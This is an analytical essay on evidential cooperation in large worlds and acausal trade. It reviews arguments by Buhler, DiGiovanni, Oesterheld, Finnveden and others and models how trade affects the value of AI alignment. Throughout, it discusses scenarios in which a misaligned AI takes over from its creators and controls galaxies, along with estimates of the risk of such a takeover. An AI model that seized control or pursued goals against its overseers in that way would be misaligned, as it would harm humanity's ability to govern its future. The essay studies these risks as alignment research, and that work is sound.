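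To support the claim about origins, he imagines that Alice plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her opponent is either Alice before lunch or a randomly chosen practitioner of ECL who shares no origin with her. Almost anyone would bet on the earlier Alice to make the same choice as her. Buhler adds that when two animals look and behave exactly alike, they usually have a common ancestor, and convergent evolution explains far fewer cases.

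The lunch test compares one agent with another, but the claim it supports is about which kind makes up most of the agents entangled with Alice, which also depends on how many of each there are. Strangers presumably vastly outnumber near-copies, since a near-copy has to match Alice in many more ways. Suppose her influence is 0.9 over each near-copy and one in a billion over each stranger. She still has more total influence over strangers if there are more than 900 million of them for every near-copy. The analogy with animals has a similar weakness. Animals on Earth are all related, whereas civilizations that arose independently have no common ancestors, so any resemblance between them is due to convergence or coincidence. The many-worlds interpretation is an exception, because some other branches share Alice's past.

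Buhler's point about fragility is harder to answer. Alice may draw a different conclusion from the same fact depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who tells her. Buhler says that on an ambitious day, he would list the conditions for entanglement, look for signs that the other player meets them, and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, he would presume that they are not entangled, decide that this presumption was too strong to be worth checking, and defect, even though he accepts the same decision theory on both days. If his choice depends on such details, only someone who resembles him in nearly every respect will reliably make the same choice, and that person probably shares his values.

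But fragility also weakens the correlation between near-copies. If a change of mood can break the correlation between Alice and her earlier self, she also has less influence over agents who share her values. The case for cooperating then depends on whether this influence shrinks more than her influence over agents with other values. For simplicity, Buhler treats entanglement as all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, moods weaken a correlation but don't necessarily remove it. The argument from fragility is therefore strongest if the decision to cooperate depends on fine details of a person's psychology, and much weaker if it depends on a few general considerations that many minds would recognize.

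### Unknown partners and cheap favors

Even if some of the agents entangled with Alice have other values, she can't help them without some idea of what they want and how common each set of values is. Buhler considers this the weakest point in the case for ECL. He sees no reason to expect, as a defender might, that these agents are probably typical of cooperators in general, about whom educated guesses are possible. Each of them reached Alice's decision by one of a few narrow paths, and it would be surprising if agents with different values were all equally likely to take them. To predict the values at the end of each path, Alice would need simulations accurate enough to track butterfly effects, and he doubts that the gains would justify running them. If she guesses badly, she gives up resources for nothing. He concludes that she should act as though she had never heard of ECL until someone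 produces evidence that she can do better.

In a footnote, he concedes that even if only a minute share of Alice's entangled agents had other values, the gains might still be fairly large if the total number were enormous or infinite. This is true of the absolute gain, but as the total grows, the number of agents who share her values grows in the same proportion, so the gain remains small relative to what she could achieve without it. With square-root returns and two equally endowed sides, each side would gain about 0.5% if the relative influence were a tenth, and about 0.005% if it were a hundredth.

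Weak influence could still justify favors that require very little sacrifice. In Oesterheld's example of the suffering reducer, the favor is worth 100 times what she gives up. If distant agents face similar choices, the favor is worthwhile as long as her influence over agents who could return it is more than a hundredth of her influence over agents who share her values. If wrong guesses about their values halve the benefit, the threshold rises to a fiftieth. Skeptics therefore need to show either that relative influence is extremely low or that opportunities this favorable are rare.

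Buhler says he stated his views more strongly than he held them, and he acknowledges that part of his case relies on intuition. He considers his essay superseded by an earlier version of DiGiovanni's, which he says makes the same case better.

DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He concludes that ECL might not guide action for humans or early AIs, and probably wouldn't for advanced superintelligences either. He later judged that the argument "basically holds up", though other questions seemed more important.

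Differences in values could weaken the evidence that one agent's choice provides about another's. Suppose two agents use the same method to choose between building a hospital and building a library. If both care most about health, the method gives both the same answer, and each choice is good evidence about the other. If one of them cares most about art instead, the method gives them different answers. To find a choice on which they correlate, we have to consider a more general question, such as whether to help others when doing so requires little sacrifice. Even then, their values can lead them to different answers, because some agents have much more to gain from trade than others.

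### A commitment that leaves the values open

Chi and Aldred describe acausal influence as a property of particular decisions rather than of agents, since two agents might correlate closely on one question and not at all on another. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a companion piece that answers common objections, they suggest that the relevant decision is a general commitment to do one's best, from now on, to benefit the combined values of one's partners in ECL. They are optimistic that many different agents would naturally think of this commitment, could make it, and would be in reasonably similar situations when considering it. If so, it doesn't matter how much their concrete options differ. They mention an unpublished argument that these differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, but their best guess is that it's wrong.

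This is a direct reply to the worry about values, because the commitment has the same content for everyone. An art lover and a suffering reducer who make it are making the same choice. However, the commitment refers to one's partners in ECL, and the dispute is about who those partners are. If they all share the agent's values, she neither gains nor loses by making the commitment. She loses if she is wrong about who they are and spends resources on agents whose choices don't correlate with hers.

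It is harder to say whether humans can make such a commitment at all. A person may sincerely intend to benefit other values and then, years later, have to choose between a project she loves and one that does much more for strangers. If she chooses the second, that might be evidence that other agents made the general commitment and are keeping it. But she is deciding now, knowing the facts of this case, so her choice may be evidence only about agents in a similar concrete situation, which brings back the problem of differing options.

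She could try to influence her later self, for instance by joining communities with different values. But the more specific the step, the fewer distant agents face a decision like it. It would also be rash to change her values irreversibly because of an argument when she might change her mind about so many of its points. An ideal agent could add a clause that cancels the commitment if the argument turns out to be confused. Humans can't reliably do this, but an AI able to modify its own goals might, so the reply is more convincing for advanced AIs than for people.

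### Correlations that nobody can check

Oesterheld notes that talk of correlated decisions makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. If two similar agents made the same choice every time, the record would show no correlation, because neither agent's choice would ever vary. The choices are correlated in the beliefs of someone who doesn't yet know what either agent will do and would change her expectation about one after learning what the other chose.

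Two agents could disagree about how strongly their choices correlate without either being mistaken about any fact. Two advanced AIs on distant planets might each have a good model of the other's code but be unable to compute everything the other will do. The first considers binding itself to cooperate, but its rules of thumb for predicting complex programs suggest that the second would respond badly, so it holds back. The second AI's rules of thumb imply that it would have reciprocated. Neither prediction gets tested, because the first AI never makes the commitment. Experience gives little feedback on what would have followed from choices nobody made, so the two AIs could go on missing the same opportunity however much mathematics and physics they learned.

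People on Earth who disagree about how alike they are can talk it over, or one of them can try cooperating and see what happens, but distant civilizations can't do either. Reasoning about the correlation can also undermine it. Suppose an agent knows that a distant stranger thinks as she does, except that she acts on ECL and the stranger does not. They then differ in the very reasoning that leads her to cooperate. She needs reason to believe their choices would still correlate after both had taken the correlation into account.

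These problems don't directly favor agents with the same values, but near-copies would share the same rules of thumb and so would tend to agree about how correlated their choices are, while agents with different histories might not. There is some reason to expect advanced minds to agree anyway, because the most efficient ways of predicting complex programs may be much the same everywhere. If so, distant superintelligences would agree closely enough to cooperate. Humans have no comparable reason to trust their own estimates, whether high or low. Nobody can test these estimates, but that doesn't justify setting the correlation to zero, which is also an estimate nobody can test.

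### Misaligned AIs elsewhere

Human decisions are probably weaker evidence about misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds and situations are likely to differ more from ours. People today decide which causes to support and how to develop AI, while an AI that has taken over from its creators decides what to do with whole galaxies, so most human choices have no obvious counterpart among its options. The decision most likely to be shared is the general commitment, which an AI could consider as well as a person could.

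Oesterheld suggests that the decisions of two AIs explicitly built on the same decision theory may correlate more strongly than those of two humans who aren't copies of each other. This would help a future AI on Earth cooperate with distant AIs, but it doesn't give present-day humans any influence over them.

A superintelligence may also know a great deal about how young civilizations behave. If so, its own choice gives it little further evidence about theirs, as in the postal worker example. Humans could still influence the AI, because they don't know what it will do. One-way influence might be enough for cooperation. Chi and Aldred consider a case in which Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice, and they tentatively conclude that Alice should help Charlie. If she follows the rule of helping whoever influences her, that is evidence that Bob follows it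 too and will help her. A misaligned AI could have a similar reason to help humans who influence it, provided that it influences someone else in turn. This still requires human choices to be evidence about the AI's choices.

A more plausible route is through the AI's creators. Other civilizations may face, or have faced, the decision humans face now about whether to try to make their AIs cooperative even if alignment fails. They want different things but are in a similar position and may weigh similar arguments. If humans make a serious effort, that is some evidence that those civilizations do too, and their efforts can affect their own AIs through ordinary causation. Chi and Aldred describe this as joining the class of civilizations that genuinely try to cooperate. They think that, roughly, everyone in this class benefits from the members that succeed.

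This route only requires humans to think like the engineers and officials who built a misaligned AI, not like the AI itself. But a civilization that failed to give its AI the values it intended may also fail to give it the intended attitude to cooperation. And if DiGiovanni is right that choices correlate mainly among agents who share values, human choices may be only weak evidence about the creators' choices too.

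### Leaving cooperation to a successor

If the skeptics are right about humans and early AIs but wrong about some later minds, an ordinary person has little reason to change her priorities because of ECL. A wiser successor, however, might be able to work out which distant agents its choices are evidence about, estimate what they value and bind itself to a compromise. Oesterheld is more optimistic about humans, but he also puts much of the emphasis on the future and thinks one of the most important things to do now is to make sure that superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

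Waiting has a drawback, however, because an agent who learns what others have chosen loses influence over them. Oesterheld's remedy is "updatelessness", the policy of acting as one would have committed to act before learning the facts. He illustrates it with a game in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, she pays him $10,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the player $100, but an updateless player still pays. A successor that reasoned this way could study distant civilizations without giving up cooperation with them. Chi and Aldred see a possible case for committing early because a successor might otherwise learn too much before it considered the question.

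If DiGiovanni's doubts also apply to advanced superintelligences, ECL adds little or nothing to the value of alignment, which then depends on what the successor does with the resources it can reach. If they apply only to humans and early AIs, humans can't secure the gains from cooperation through their choices today. But an aligned successor could still trade on behalf of human values, so if a misaligned AI took control, humanity could lose the chance to trade as well as the resources within reach.

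## What changes when the successor is aligned or misaligned

A successor can affect human values in three ways. It can use its own resources in ways that are better or worse by human standards. If it cooperates with distant civilizations, some of them will promote human values in places it can never reach. And if it is misaligned, it may still promote human-like values to some extent in its own region, because distant civilizations that hold such values can offer it something in return.

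Suppose that Earth's successor controls a thousand galaxies. An aligned successor that doesn't trade fills all of them with flourishing societies. If it trades, it might turn a hundred of them into crystal lattices, while distant civilizations that value lattices create as many flourishing societies as 150 galaxies could hold. The total is then equivalent to 1,050 galaxies of flourishing societies. A misaligned AI that doesn't trade makes only paperclips. If it trades, it might leave 50 galaxies to flourishing societies, because distant civilizations with human-like values make paperclips for it. If those civilizations give up 30 galaxies' worth of flourishing to do so, the net gain in flourishing is 20 galaxies' worth.

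In this example, alignment is worth 1,000 galaxies without trade and 1,030 with it, because trade adds 50 under the aligned successor and 20 under the misaligned one. If these gains were reversed, alignment would be worth 970. Large gains from trade can therefore leave the value of alignment almost unchanged, if the gains to human values are similar under either successor.

### What the successor does with its own resources

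In April 2024, Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, asked others in the field whether a future under a misaligned AI "rounds to zero" by their own values. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that, leaving trade aside, a future under human control would be worth about two thirds as much as one he controlled himself, and a future under AI control about a ninth as much. By these figures, human control is six times as good as AI control, but he had very little confidence in them.

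He was optimistic about humans because he thought it was fairly natural for people to reflect and grow wiser, and that those who didn't would probably have little use for distant galaxies. The very rich already spend a fair part of their money on altruism and much of the rest on status goods, which are unlikely to use up resources on that scale. He therefore expected more than half the resources to go to whatever careful, altruistic reflection recommended. He also thought his own considered values were probably close to those of many other people, and that small differences wouldn't matter much. An AI that has taken over is a different case, because the takeover is evidence about its values. Its creators evidently failed to give it an aversion to seizing control.

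Greenblatt thought a misaligned AI would be considerably better than a future in which nobody makes much use of the galaxies, but somewhat worse than one in which Earth produces no spacefaring civilization, since aliens might then use some of the space. Finnveden once estimated that aliens would eventually reach about two thirds of the space that a civilization from Earth could reach before them.

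In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt return to the question using a different scale. Zero is a future run by an AI that maximizes something Greenblatt doesn't care about, and the top is the future he would choose after thinking very hard and deferring to whomever he considered most reasonable. He guesses that if humans stay in control, remain basically sane, and live in countries about as democratic as France, the future gets only 10% to 20% of the way from zero to the top. He attributes most of the loss to people not trying very hard to work out what to do with the resources, and some to disagreements that remain even after people have become much better at reasoning.

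The new zero point already includes whatever the AI does for human-like values through acausal trade, but this explains little of the drop. If trade made the AI's future worth a ninth of the best one, the earlier estimate of two thirds for human control would fall only to about 0.63 on the new scale. Greenblatt seems to have become more pessimistic about what humans would do with the galaxies, which makes preventing AI takeover less valuable compared with improving how humans use their power. He compares two futures. In the first, the risk of an AI takeover is 5% and humans otherwise achieve 10% of the possible value, for an expected value of 9.5%. In the second, the risk is 80% but humans otherwise achieve 50%, for an expected value of 10%. He says exchanging the first for the second would be terrible, and he still thinks most people in the field should work on preventing takeover, because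 they can do more about it.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the low estimates for AI control. It suggests that they often rest on the stereotype of an AI that maximizes paperclips, and on the assumption that AIs will have alien or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to align them. Its evidence for this is an informal Twitter poll. Even if the paper is right about what the estimates rest on, that only removes a bad reason for thinking that misaligned AIs would create little of value, and doesn't show that they would create a lot.

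If the dissenters are right, trade adds less because the AI's values already overlap with human values. Suppose an AI could produce 7 units of good by human standards if it compromised with human values. If its preferred use of the same resources would already produce 6, the compromise would add only 1.

### What distant civilizations do in return

An aligned successor gets help from distant civilizations only if it cooperates, and sharing human values doesn't guarantee that it will. It might accept causal decision theory, or misjudge what those civilizations want. Finnveden therefore thinks it matters whether humanity builds a healthy and philosophically competent civilization, which he notes was already important for other reasons. Such a civilization would be better placed to cooperate than people are today, partly because it would be deciding directly what to do with the universe.

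An aligned superintelligence might also have more influence over useful partners. Chi and Aldred suspect that misaligned superintelligences have the most power to benefit humans but that humans can barely influence them, while near-copies are easier to influence but can offer less. An aligned superintelligence could influence powerful partners if its decisions correlate with those of other superintelligences.

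A successor's region is a small part of the universe, which limits both the room for human values there and what the successor can offer others. Its size reduces both in the same proportion, so Greenblatt argues that the region's smallness is no reason to expect help from elsewhere to far exceed what the successor does at home. He still thinks it reasonably likely that most of the value comes from trade, because civilizations may differ greatly in how much they care about different universes.

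In the same exchange, he guessed that the marginal gains from trade might be about 10% of the value of our universe, but said he was wildly uncertain. Wei Dai, who also writes about decision theory, was more worried that a misaligned AI would have a harmful influence on distant civilizations. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also disagree about how large such risks are. When they rank what causes the most variation in how well the future goes, Shlegeris puts acausal risks third, ahead of the question of which humans end up in control, while Greenblatt puts them below that question, in a longer list of lesser problems.

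### What a misaligned AI might do for human-like values

Greenblatt guessed that perhaps half of the value of a future under a misaligned AI comes from acausal trade and half from the AI's own pursuits. If those pursuits are worth a ninth as much as the future he would create himself, trade adds another ninth, for a total of two ninths.

If neither side traded, these figures would put human control ahead of AI control by five ninths of the value he would achieve himself. If only the AI traded, the gap would shrink to four ninths. But humans could trade too, and if they gained more than a ninth, trade would widen the gap. His guess of 10% for the gains from trade is close to a ninth, so on his numbers trade would hardly change the value of alignment. He didn't make this calculation himself, and the inputs are all too uncertain to give much confidence in the result.

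A misaligned AI would benefit human-like values through acausal cooperation only if it cared about what happens across the universe and accepted some kind of acausal reasoning. Finnveden warns that neither may be true by default. Distant civilizations with human-like values would also have to exist, with resources to spare and a fair idea of the AI's goals.

How much of its resources the AI would give up depends on how quickly its returns from additional resources diminish. An AI that values the last galaxy as much as the first could still trade, as Alice did with Bob, but it would probably give up only a small part of its resources.

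Such trade would also serve the values of the distant buyers, who may care very little about the people who built the AI. A civilization that wants as many flourishing minds as possible might prefer that the AI create new ones, if that takes fewer resources than keeping humans alive. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that an aligned civilization spend a small part of its resources on getting misaligned AIs to spare humans, but general trade on behalf of human-like values need not include such a deal.

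The buyers also have to give up resources in exchange. In the example with a thousand galaxies, the misaligned AI's region would contain 50 galaxies of flourishing societies, but the net gain for human values would be only 20 galaxies, because the buyers gave up the equivalent of 30. If Greenblatt's half refers to what happens in the AI's own region, it overstates how much trade makes up for the loss of control.

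ECL might also reduce the loss by giving humans a reason to care about what the AI wants, if human choices are evidence about the choices of distant misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks this is unlikely to make work against misalignment less than half as useful. He would be surprised if ECL recommended giving a random AI's values more than half the weight of one's own. Even at half weight, an AI that replaced 10 units of human value with 10 units of its own would cause a net loss of 5. The case for giving weight to the values of evolved aliens is stronger, and Finnveden tentatively estimates that it makes benefiting them 1.5 to 10 times as important.

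### A model with two kinds of successor

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how these effects combine. As in the earlier example, a civilization can produce 10 for its own values and 0 for the other side's, or compromise and produce 7 for each. It can also split its resources between these options. A share *p* of civilizations has successors with human values, and the rest have misaligned AIs that all share one other set of values. Everyone trades, and the Nash rule divides the gains, measured against what each set of values would get without trade.

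Without trade, human values get an average of 10*p* per civilization. With trade, they get more at every share between 0 and 1:

| Share of successors with human values | Average without trade | Average with trade |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 80% | 8 | 8.6 |

The formula behind the first row is short. When human values are in the minority, efficient plans have some civilizations compromising and the rest working only for the AIs' goal. Each time a civilization switches to compromising, human values gain 7 and the AIs' goal loses 3. If human values average *H*, the AIs' goal therefore averages 10 − 3*H*/7, compared with 10(1 − *p*) without trade. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two gains,

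(*H* − 10*p*) × (10*p* − 3*H*/7),

which is largest when *H* is about 16.7*p*. At a share of 42%, *H* reaches 7 and every civilization is compromising. Nothing changes from there to 58%. Above 58%, the two sides swap roles, and human values get 10 − 7.1(1 − *p*).

The value of alignment is the difference that it makes to human values, summed over all civilizations, when one successor has human values instead of being a misaligned AI. The next table splits this difference into what each kind of successor adds compared with an empty region:

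| Share of successors with human values | Added by an aligned successor | Added by a misaligned AI | Value of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, without trade | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Below 42% | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 42% to 58% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Above 58% | 10 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

When human-valued successors are rare, one more of them adds more for human values than it could produce by itself, because there are plenty of AIs to trade with. One more misaligned AI adds nothing, even though at a share of 20% the average misaligned AI produces about 2.4 for human values if every human-valued successor compromises. The human-valued successors have only so much to offer and already have more partners than they need, so when another AI joins in, the others do correspondingly less.

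When the two kinds are about equally common, every civilization makes the same compromise, so human values get 7 from a region whoever controls it. This is the argument that alignment is superfluous. Oesterheld objects that each civilization's values help determine the compromise. In this range, slightly changing the weights on the two sets of values doesn't change what anyone does.

When most successors already have human values, misaligned AIs are the scarce partners. Another human-valued successor adds only the 10 it can produce alone, while a misaligned AI adds 2.9, because it accepts favors that human-valued successors give up very little to provide.

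Trade therefore makes early alignment successes more valuable and later ones less valuable. These changes cancel out over the whole range, because replacing every misaligned AI with a successor that has human values raises the average for human values from 0 to 10 whether or not anyone trades.

### How much depends on the details

Alignment is worth nothing over a range of shares because each civilization has only a few options. That range disappears if each civilization can divide 100 units of resources as it likes, with square-root returns for both sets of values. At shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, human values then average 4.2, 7.1 and 9.1, and the value of alignment is 11.8, 7.7 and 5.6. The value of alignment drops below the no-trade figure of 10 at a share of about 30%. A misaligned AI is always worth something to human values in this version, from 1.9 at a share of 20% to 4.6 at 80%.

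The model also treats each set of values as a single bargainer, however many civilizations hold it. If every civilization bargains for itself, common values get more of the gains from trade and rare values get less. Under the original payoffs, human values then get 2.5 at a share of 20%, where alignment is worth 15.3, and 8.9 at a share of 80%, where alignment is worth 6.6. Alignment is still worth more when human values are rarer.

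Some successors won't trade at all. When human values have a 20% share, they still get 3.3 even if almost two thirds of the misaligned AIs refuse, because the remaining third are enough to trade with. If only a tenth of the AIs trade, however, human values get 2.2, barely more than the 2 they would get without trade, and the value of alignment returns to about 9.7. A human-valued successor that refuses to trade adds only the 10 it produces itself. So when human values are rare, the extra value of alignment depends on the successor's decision theory as well as its values.

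Misaligned AIs would also have different goals from one another, possibly very different ones, because of differences in training and accidents. Evolved aliens would add still more goals. With square-root returns and ten equally common sets of values, each set gets an average of 1 without trade and about 3.2 with it. With a hundred sets, each gets 0.1 without trade and 1 with it. Trade therefore matters much more when values are more varied, provided that each civilization can serve many goals at once and knows what they are.

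Chi and Aldred warn that their million-agent model of cooperation ignores the likelihood that cooperators can do more for one another when their values are more diverse. In some models, this effect is strong enough to reverse whether having more agents with one's own values is a reason for or against cooperating. In the two-option model here, the gain from trade rises from 1.3 when the share of such agents is 20% to 2.8 at 42%, then falls to 0.6 at 80%. They also point out that a very small group may be better off refusing to cooperate if the help each set of values receives is proportional to how many agents hold it. The Nash rule avoids this by assumption, since it never leaves either side worse off than without trade.

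This also assumes that every successor's choice is equally good evidence about all the others. If it is weaker evidence about successors with different values, which DiGiovanni thinks is plausible, the gains shrink and the value of alignment moves back toward 10.

### When civilizations succeed or fail together

People on Earth can change the share *p* only through their own success or failure, which shifts it by one civilization's worth, next to nothing in a large universe. The small size of this change doesn't by itself affect the comparison, because one civilization also makes a tiny difference without trade. The comparison depends on whether the other civilizations respond to the change.

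Distant civilizations can't observe what happened on Earth, so they trade based on their estimates of how common each set of values is. Suppose the share is 20% and Earth aligns its AI through luck that none of them could have predicted. They won't do anything more for human values as a result. Earth's region produces 7 for human values instead of the 2.4 that an average misaligned AI would have produced, a gain of 4.6. The other 12.1 of the 16.7 comes from better terms elsewhere, which arise only if distant civilizations expect more human-valued successors and adjust what they do.

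They could expect more if success has causes they can foresee. One is the difficulty of the technical problem. Mathematics is the same everywhere, and young civilizations may well try similar methods, so if alignment is easy for humans, it is probably easy for many others. Another is how seriously species at this stage take the problem. Earth's effort is some evidence about this, and a distant superintelligence that studied such species could predict it.

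If Earth's choices are linked to those of many civilizations in this way, *p* can change by a large amount, so the value of alignment has to be averaged over the whole change. In the two-option model, raising *p* from 20% to 50% adds 3.7 to the average for human values, while raising it from 50% to 80% adds only 1.6. Without trade, each of these changes would add 3.

Shared causes also make a mixed universe less likely. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%. He could be unsure whether the problem is hard, in which case nearly all civilizations like ours fail, or easy, in which case nearly all succeed, rather than expecting 35% of them to fail. Trade between human-valued successors and misaligned AIs needs both to exist in reasonable numbers. If the share of human-valued successors is certain to be 50%, trade in the two-option model raises the average for human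 values from 5 to 7. If the share is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the expected average with trade is 5.2. With square-root returns, the average with trade is 7.1 in the first case and 5.9 in the second. The more strongly the fates of civilizations are linked, the less likely it is that successful civilizations elsewhere will make up for the loss to human values from a failure on Earth.

Alignment effort on Earth may also be evidence of effort by species with different values. If a species that values lattices aligns its AI, the share of successors with human values stays the same. The effort elsewhere therefore changes only whom agents with human values can trade with. That could help if the values of evolved species are closer to human ones than those of misaligned AIs, or easier to guess.

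It also means that the chance of success on Earth is a poor guide to *p*. Suppose half of all human-like species align their AIs, but such species make up only a tenth of all civilizations. Successors with human values are then about 5% of the total. At that share, trade raises the value of alignment in both versions of the model, even though human-like species succeed half the time.

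## How much other civilizations' values should count beside alignment

Suppose a research team can spend its next year making AI more likely to be aligned, or making sure that an AI that ends up misaligned at least treats other civilizations well. The first project mainly benefits human values, while the second mainly benefits strangers, including aliens the AI might meet in space and distant civilizations it can only reason about. *Project Ideas*, from the research organization Forethought, considers an AI's interaction with others better if it leaves them better off by their own standards, ideally without much disadvantage to the AI.

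The team's choice depends partly on how much a benefit to another civilization's values should count relative to an equal benefit to the team's own. Finnveden derives a formula for this and uses it to estimate that ECL makes benefiting evolved aliens 1.5 to 10 times as important.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose there are *N* distant civilizations, numbered 1 to *N*. The value overlap *v*(*i*) measures how much the team cares about a benefit to civilization *i*'s values, relative to an equal benefit to its own. An overlap of 1 means the team cares equally about both, and an overlap of 0 means it is indifferent to civilization *i*'s values. The team can either benefit its own values by *x* units, where *x* is less than 1, or benefit a randomly chosen civilization's values by 1 unit.

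Without ECL, the team cares about the stranger only as far as their values overlap. The benefit to a random civilization is therefore worth the average overlap,

*f* = Σ*v*(*i*) / *N*,

and the team should help the stranger if *x* is less than *f*.

ECL adds the choices of everyone else. Let *c*(*i*) be the team's acausal influence over civilization *i*, meaning the extra probability that civilization *i* makes the analogous choice if the team makes its own. If the team benefits its own values, each civilization becomes more likely, by *c*(*i*), to benefit its own values by *x* units. The team values that at *x* × *v*(*i*), so the total is *x* × Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*). If the team helps a random civilization, each of the others becomes more likely, again by *c*(*i*), to help a random civilization too. The team values each such act at *f*, so the total is *f* × Σ*c*(*i*). The team's own act is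 one more term in each sum, and it hardly matters when *N* is large. Helping the stranger is therefore better when

*x* < *f* × Σ*c*(*i*) / Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).

The right-hand side is what a benefit to a random civilization is worth under ECL. The fraction, which compares the team's total influence with its influence weighted by shared values, is the factor by which ECL raises that worth.

Finnveden rewrites this in terms that are easier to guess at. Let *a* be the average influence over civilizations weighted by overlap, and *b* the average weighted by lack of overlap:

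*a* = Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / Σ*v*(*i*)

*b* = Σ*c*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)) / Σ(1 − *v*(*i*)).

Since the overlaps add up to *Nf*, the sum Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) equals *Nfa*, and the rest of the influence adds up to *N*(1 − *f*)*b*. Substituting these gives

*f* × [*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*] / (*fa*) = *f* + (*b*/*a*)(1 − *f*).

The first term is how much the team would care about strangers without ECL, and the second is what ECL adds. If the team has no influence over civilizations with different values, *b* is 0 and ECL adds nothing. If the team has as much influence over them as over civilizations that share its values, a benefit to a random stranger is worth as much as a benefit to the team's own values.

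### Finnveden's numbers

To estimate *f*, Finnveden considers two ways his own values might turn out on reflection. He puts a one-third chance on fairly simple values, such as a concern for pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. He puts a two-thirds chance on complex values that depend on accidents of human evolution, and guesses that he would then value benefits to distant evolved civilizations at 10% of benefits to his own. The weighted average is ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10%, or about 18%.

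For *b*/*a* he says he is "pretty clueless" and guesses a third. The formula then gives 0.18 + ⅓ × 0.82, or about 0.45. ECL raises the worth of a benefit to a random civilization from 0.18 to 0.45, a factor of about 2.5. When the alignment project yields 0.3 units for the team's own values for every unit the other project yields for strangers, the team should choose alignment if it ignores ECL and the other project if it accounts for ECL. At 0.5 units, it should choose alignment either way.

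Finnveden calls these numbers terrible, and his range of 1.5 to 10 is a guess at where more thought would lead him. The next table shows how much a benefit to a random civilization is worth, depending on both inputs. The numbers in parentheses are the factors by which ECL raises that worth.

| Average overlap *f* | *b*/*a* = 0 | *b*/*a* = 1/10 | *b*/*a* = 1/3 | *b*/*a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
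| 5% | 0.05 (1) | 0.15 (2.9) | 0.37 (7.3) | 1 (20) |
| 18% | 0.18 (1) | 0.26 (1.5) | 0.45 (2.5) | 1 (5.6) |
| 50% | 0.50 (1) | 0.55 (1.1) | 0.67 (1.3) | 1 (2) |

ECL makes the largest relative difference to people who care little about aliens to begin with. If someone already values aliens' goals half as much as her own, ECL can at most double her concern for them. It can increase her concern tenfold only if she started out valuing their goals at most 10% as much as her own, or if she somehow has more influence over those who disagree with her than over those who agree.

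Oesterheld disagrees with Buhler and DiGiovanni about this same unknown ratio, *b*/*a*. Finnveden refers readers to Oesterheld's discussion and to a blog post by Treutlein that proposes a "wager" in favor of assuming high correlations. One reader objected that the wager only supports acting as though one correlates with agents who aren't exact copies. Such agents could still share one's values, so the wager gives no reason to expect a high *b*/*a*. Finnveden had more evidence when he considered other humans' values in *Implications of ECL*, because we know how some humans with different values have thought about ECL, and we don't know this for aliens. People who mainly want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering have thought about it in similar ways, and he felt that his decisions were at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as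 about people who do.

His two guesses also interact in a way that raises the result. Suppose his values are complex and every distant civilization overlaps with them by exactly 10%. A civilization then does him the same amount of good whether it produces a unit for its own values or for a random stranger's, so he has no reason to prefer that civilizations pursue their own values. In the formula, *a* and *b* are equal whenever every civilization has the same overlap. A *b*/*a* of a third fits better when some civilizations share his values completely and the rest not at all. If *b*/*a* is a third when his values are simple and 1 when they are complex, the average worth is about 0.85 and the factor is nearly 5. In reality, overlap would vary and influence would probably be greater where overlap is greater, so the answer for complex values should be somewhat lower.

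Finnveden also averages over his moral uncertainty as though it were ordinary uncertainty, which he says is by no means obviously right.

### Do others face the same choice?

The derivation assumes that other civilizations face the same kind of choice as the team, gaining *x* units when they favor themselves and providing 1 unit when they help a stranger. Finnveden calls this assumption "a bit shaky" but good enough for a first analysis. Other civilizations might be deciding between aligning their AIs and making them cooperative, as people on Earth are. Or they might have quite different options but still be weighing whether to benefit only their own values or a broad range of them.

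A civilization that faces no such choice has a *c*(*i*) of 0 and drops out of both sums, which makes the assumption less demanding. Finnveden can therefore ignore civilizations with purely local values, which have no reason to think about ECL. He sets misaligned AIs aside in the same way. If half of all potential beneficiaries are civilizations whose goals are worthless to the team and whose choices are independent of its own, *f* falls from 0.18 to 0.09 and the worth under ECL falls from 0.45 to 0.23, but the factor of 2.5 stays the same.

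It matters which civilizations ever decide how cooperative to make an AI. If only species much like humans do, and these species also tend to share human values, the team mostly influences civilizations that would have benefited its values anyway.

Civilizations could also have unequal opportunities to help. Suppose Earth can provide a full unit to strangers, but a typical civilization making the analogous choice can provide only half a unit. Then the team gets half as much in return, and it should help only if *x* is below 0.23. If others can provide two units, the cutoff rises to 0.9. The team could avoid this problem by treating the correlated choice as a rule instead of a single act. The rule would be to help strangers whenever the sacrifice is less than some fraction of the benefit, and each civilization would apply it to its own opportunities. As long as civilizations with different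 values have similar ranges of opportunities, the best cutoff is still 0.45, even for a civilization whose present opportunity is unusually good. But the team's choice then has to be evidence about who follows the rule, and, as discussed earlier, it is unclear whether humans can make such general commitments.

Soto (2024), in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, builds a related model that separates influence over civilizations with one's own values from influence over those without them. The model also includes what Soto calls negative evidence. Choosing one project is evidence that others choose it too, but also that they neglect the projects it competes with. Finnveden's formula covers this when there are only two options, because it compares the gain from helping strangers with what the team loses when its counterparts stop serving their own values. With more options, *x*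 depends on what the new project replaces. If the project takes people away from preventing engineered pandemics, the team's counterparts are probably doing the same, so *x* should be the value of preventing pandemics, not the value of alignment.

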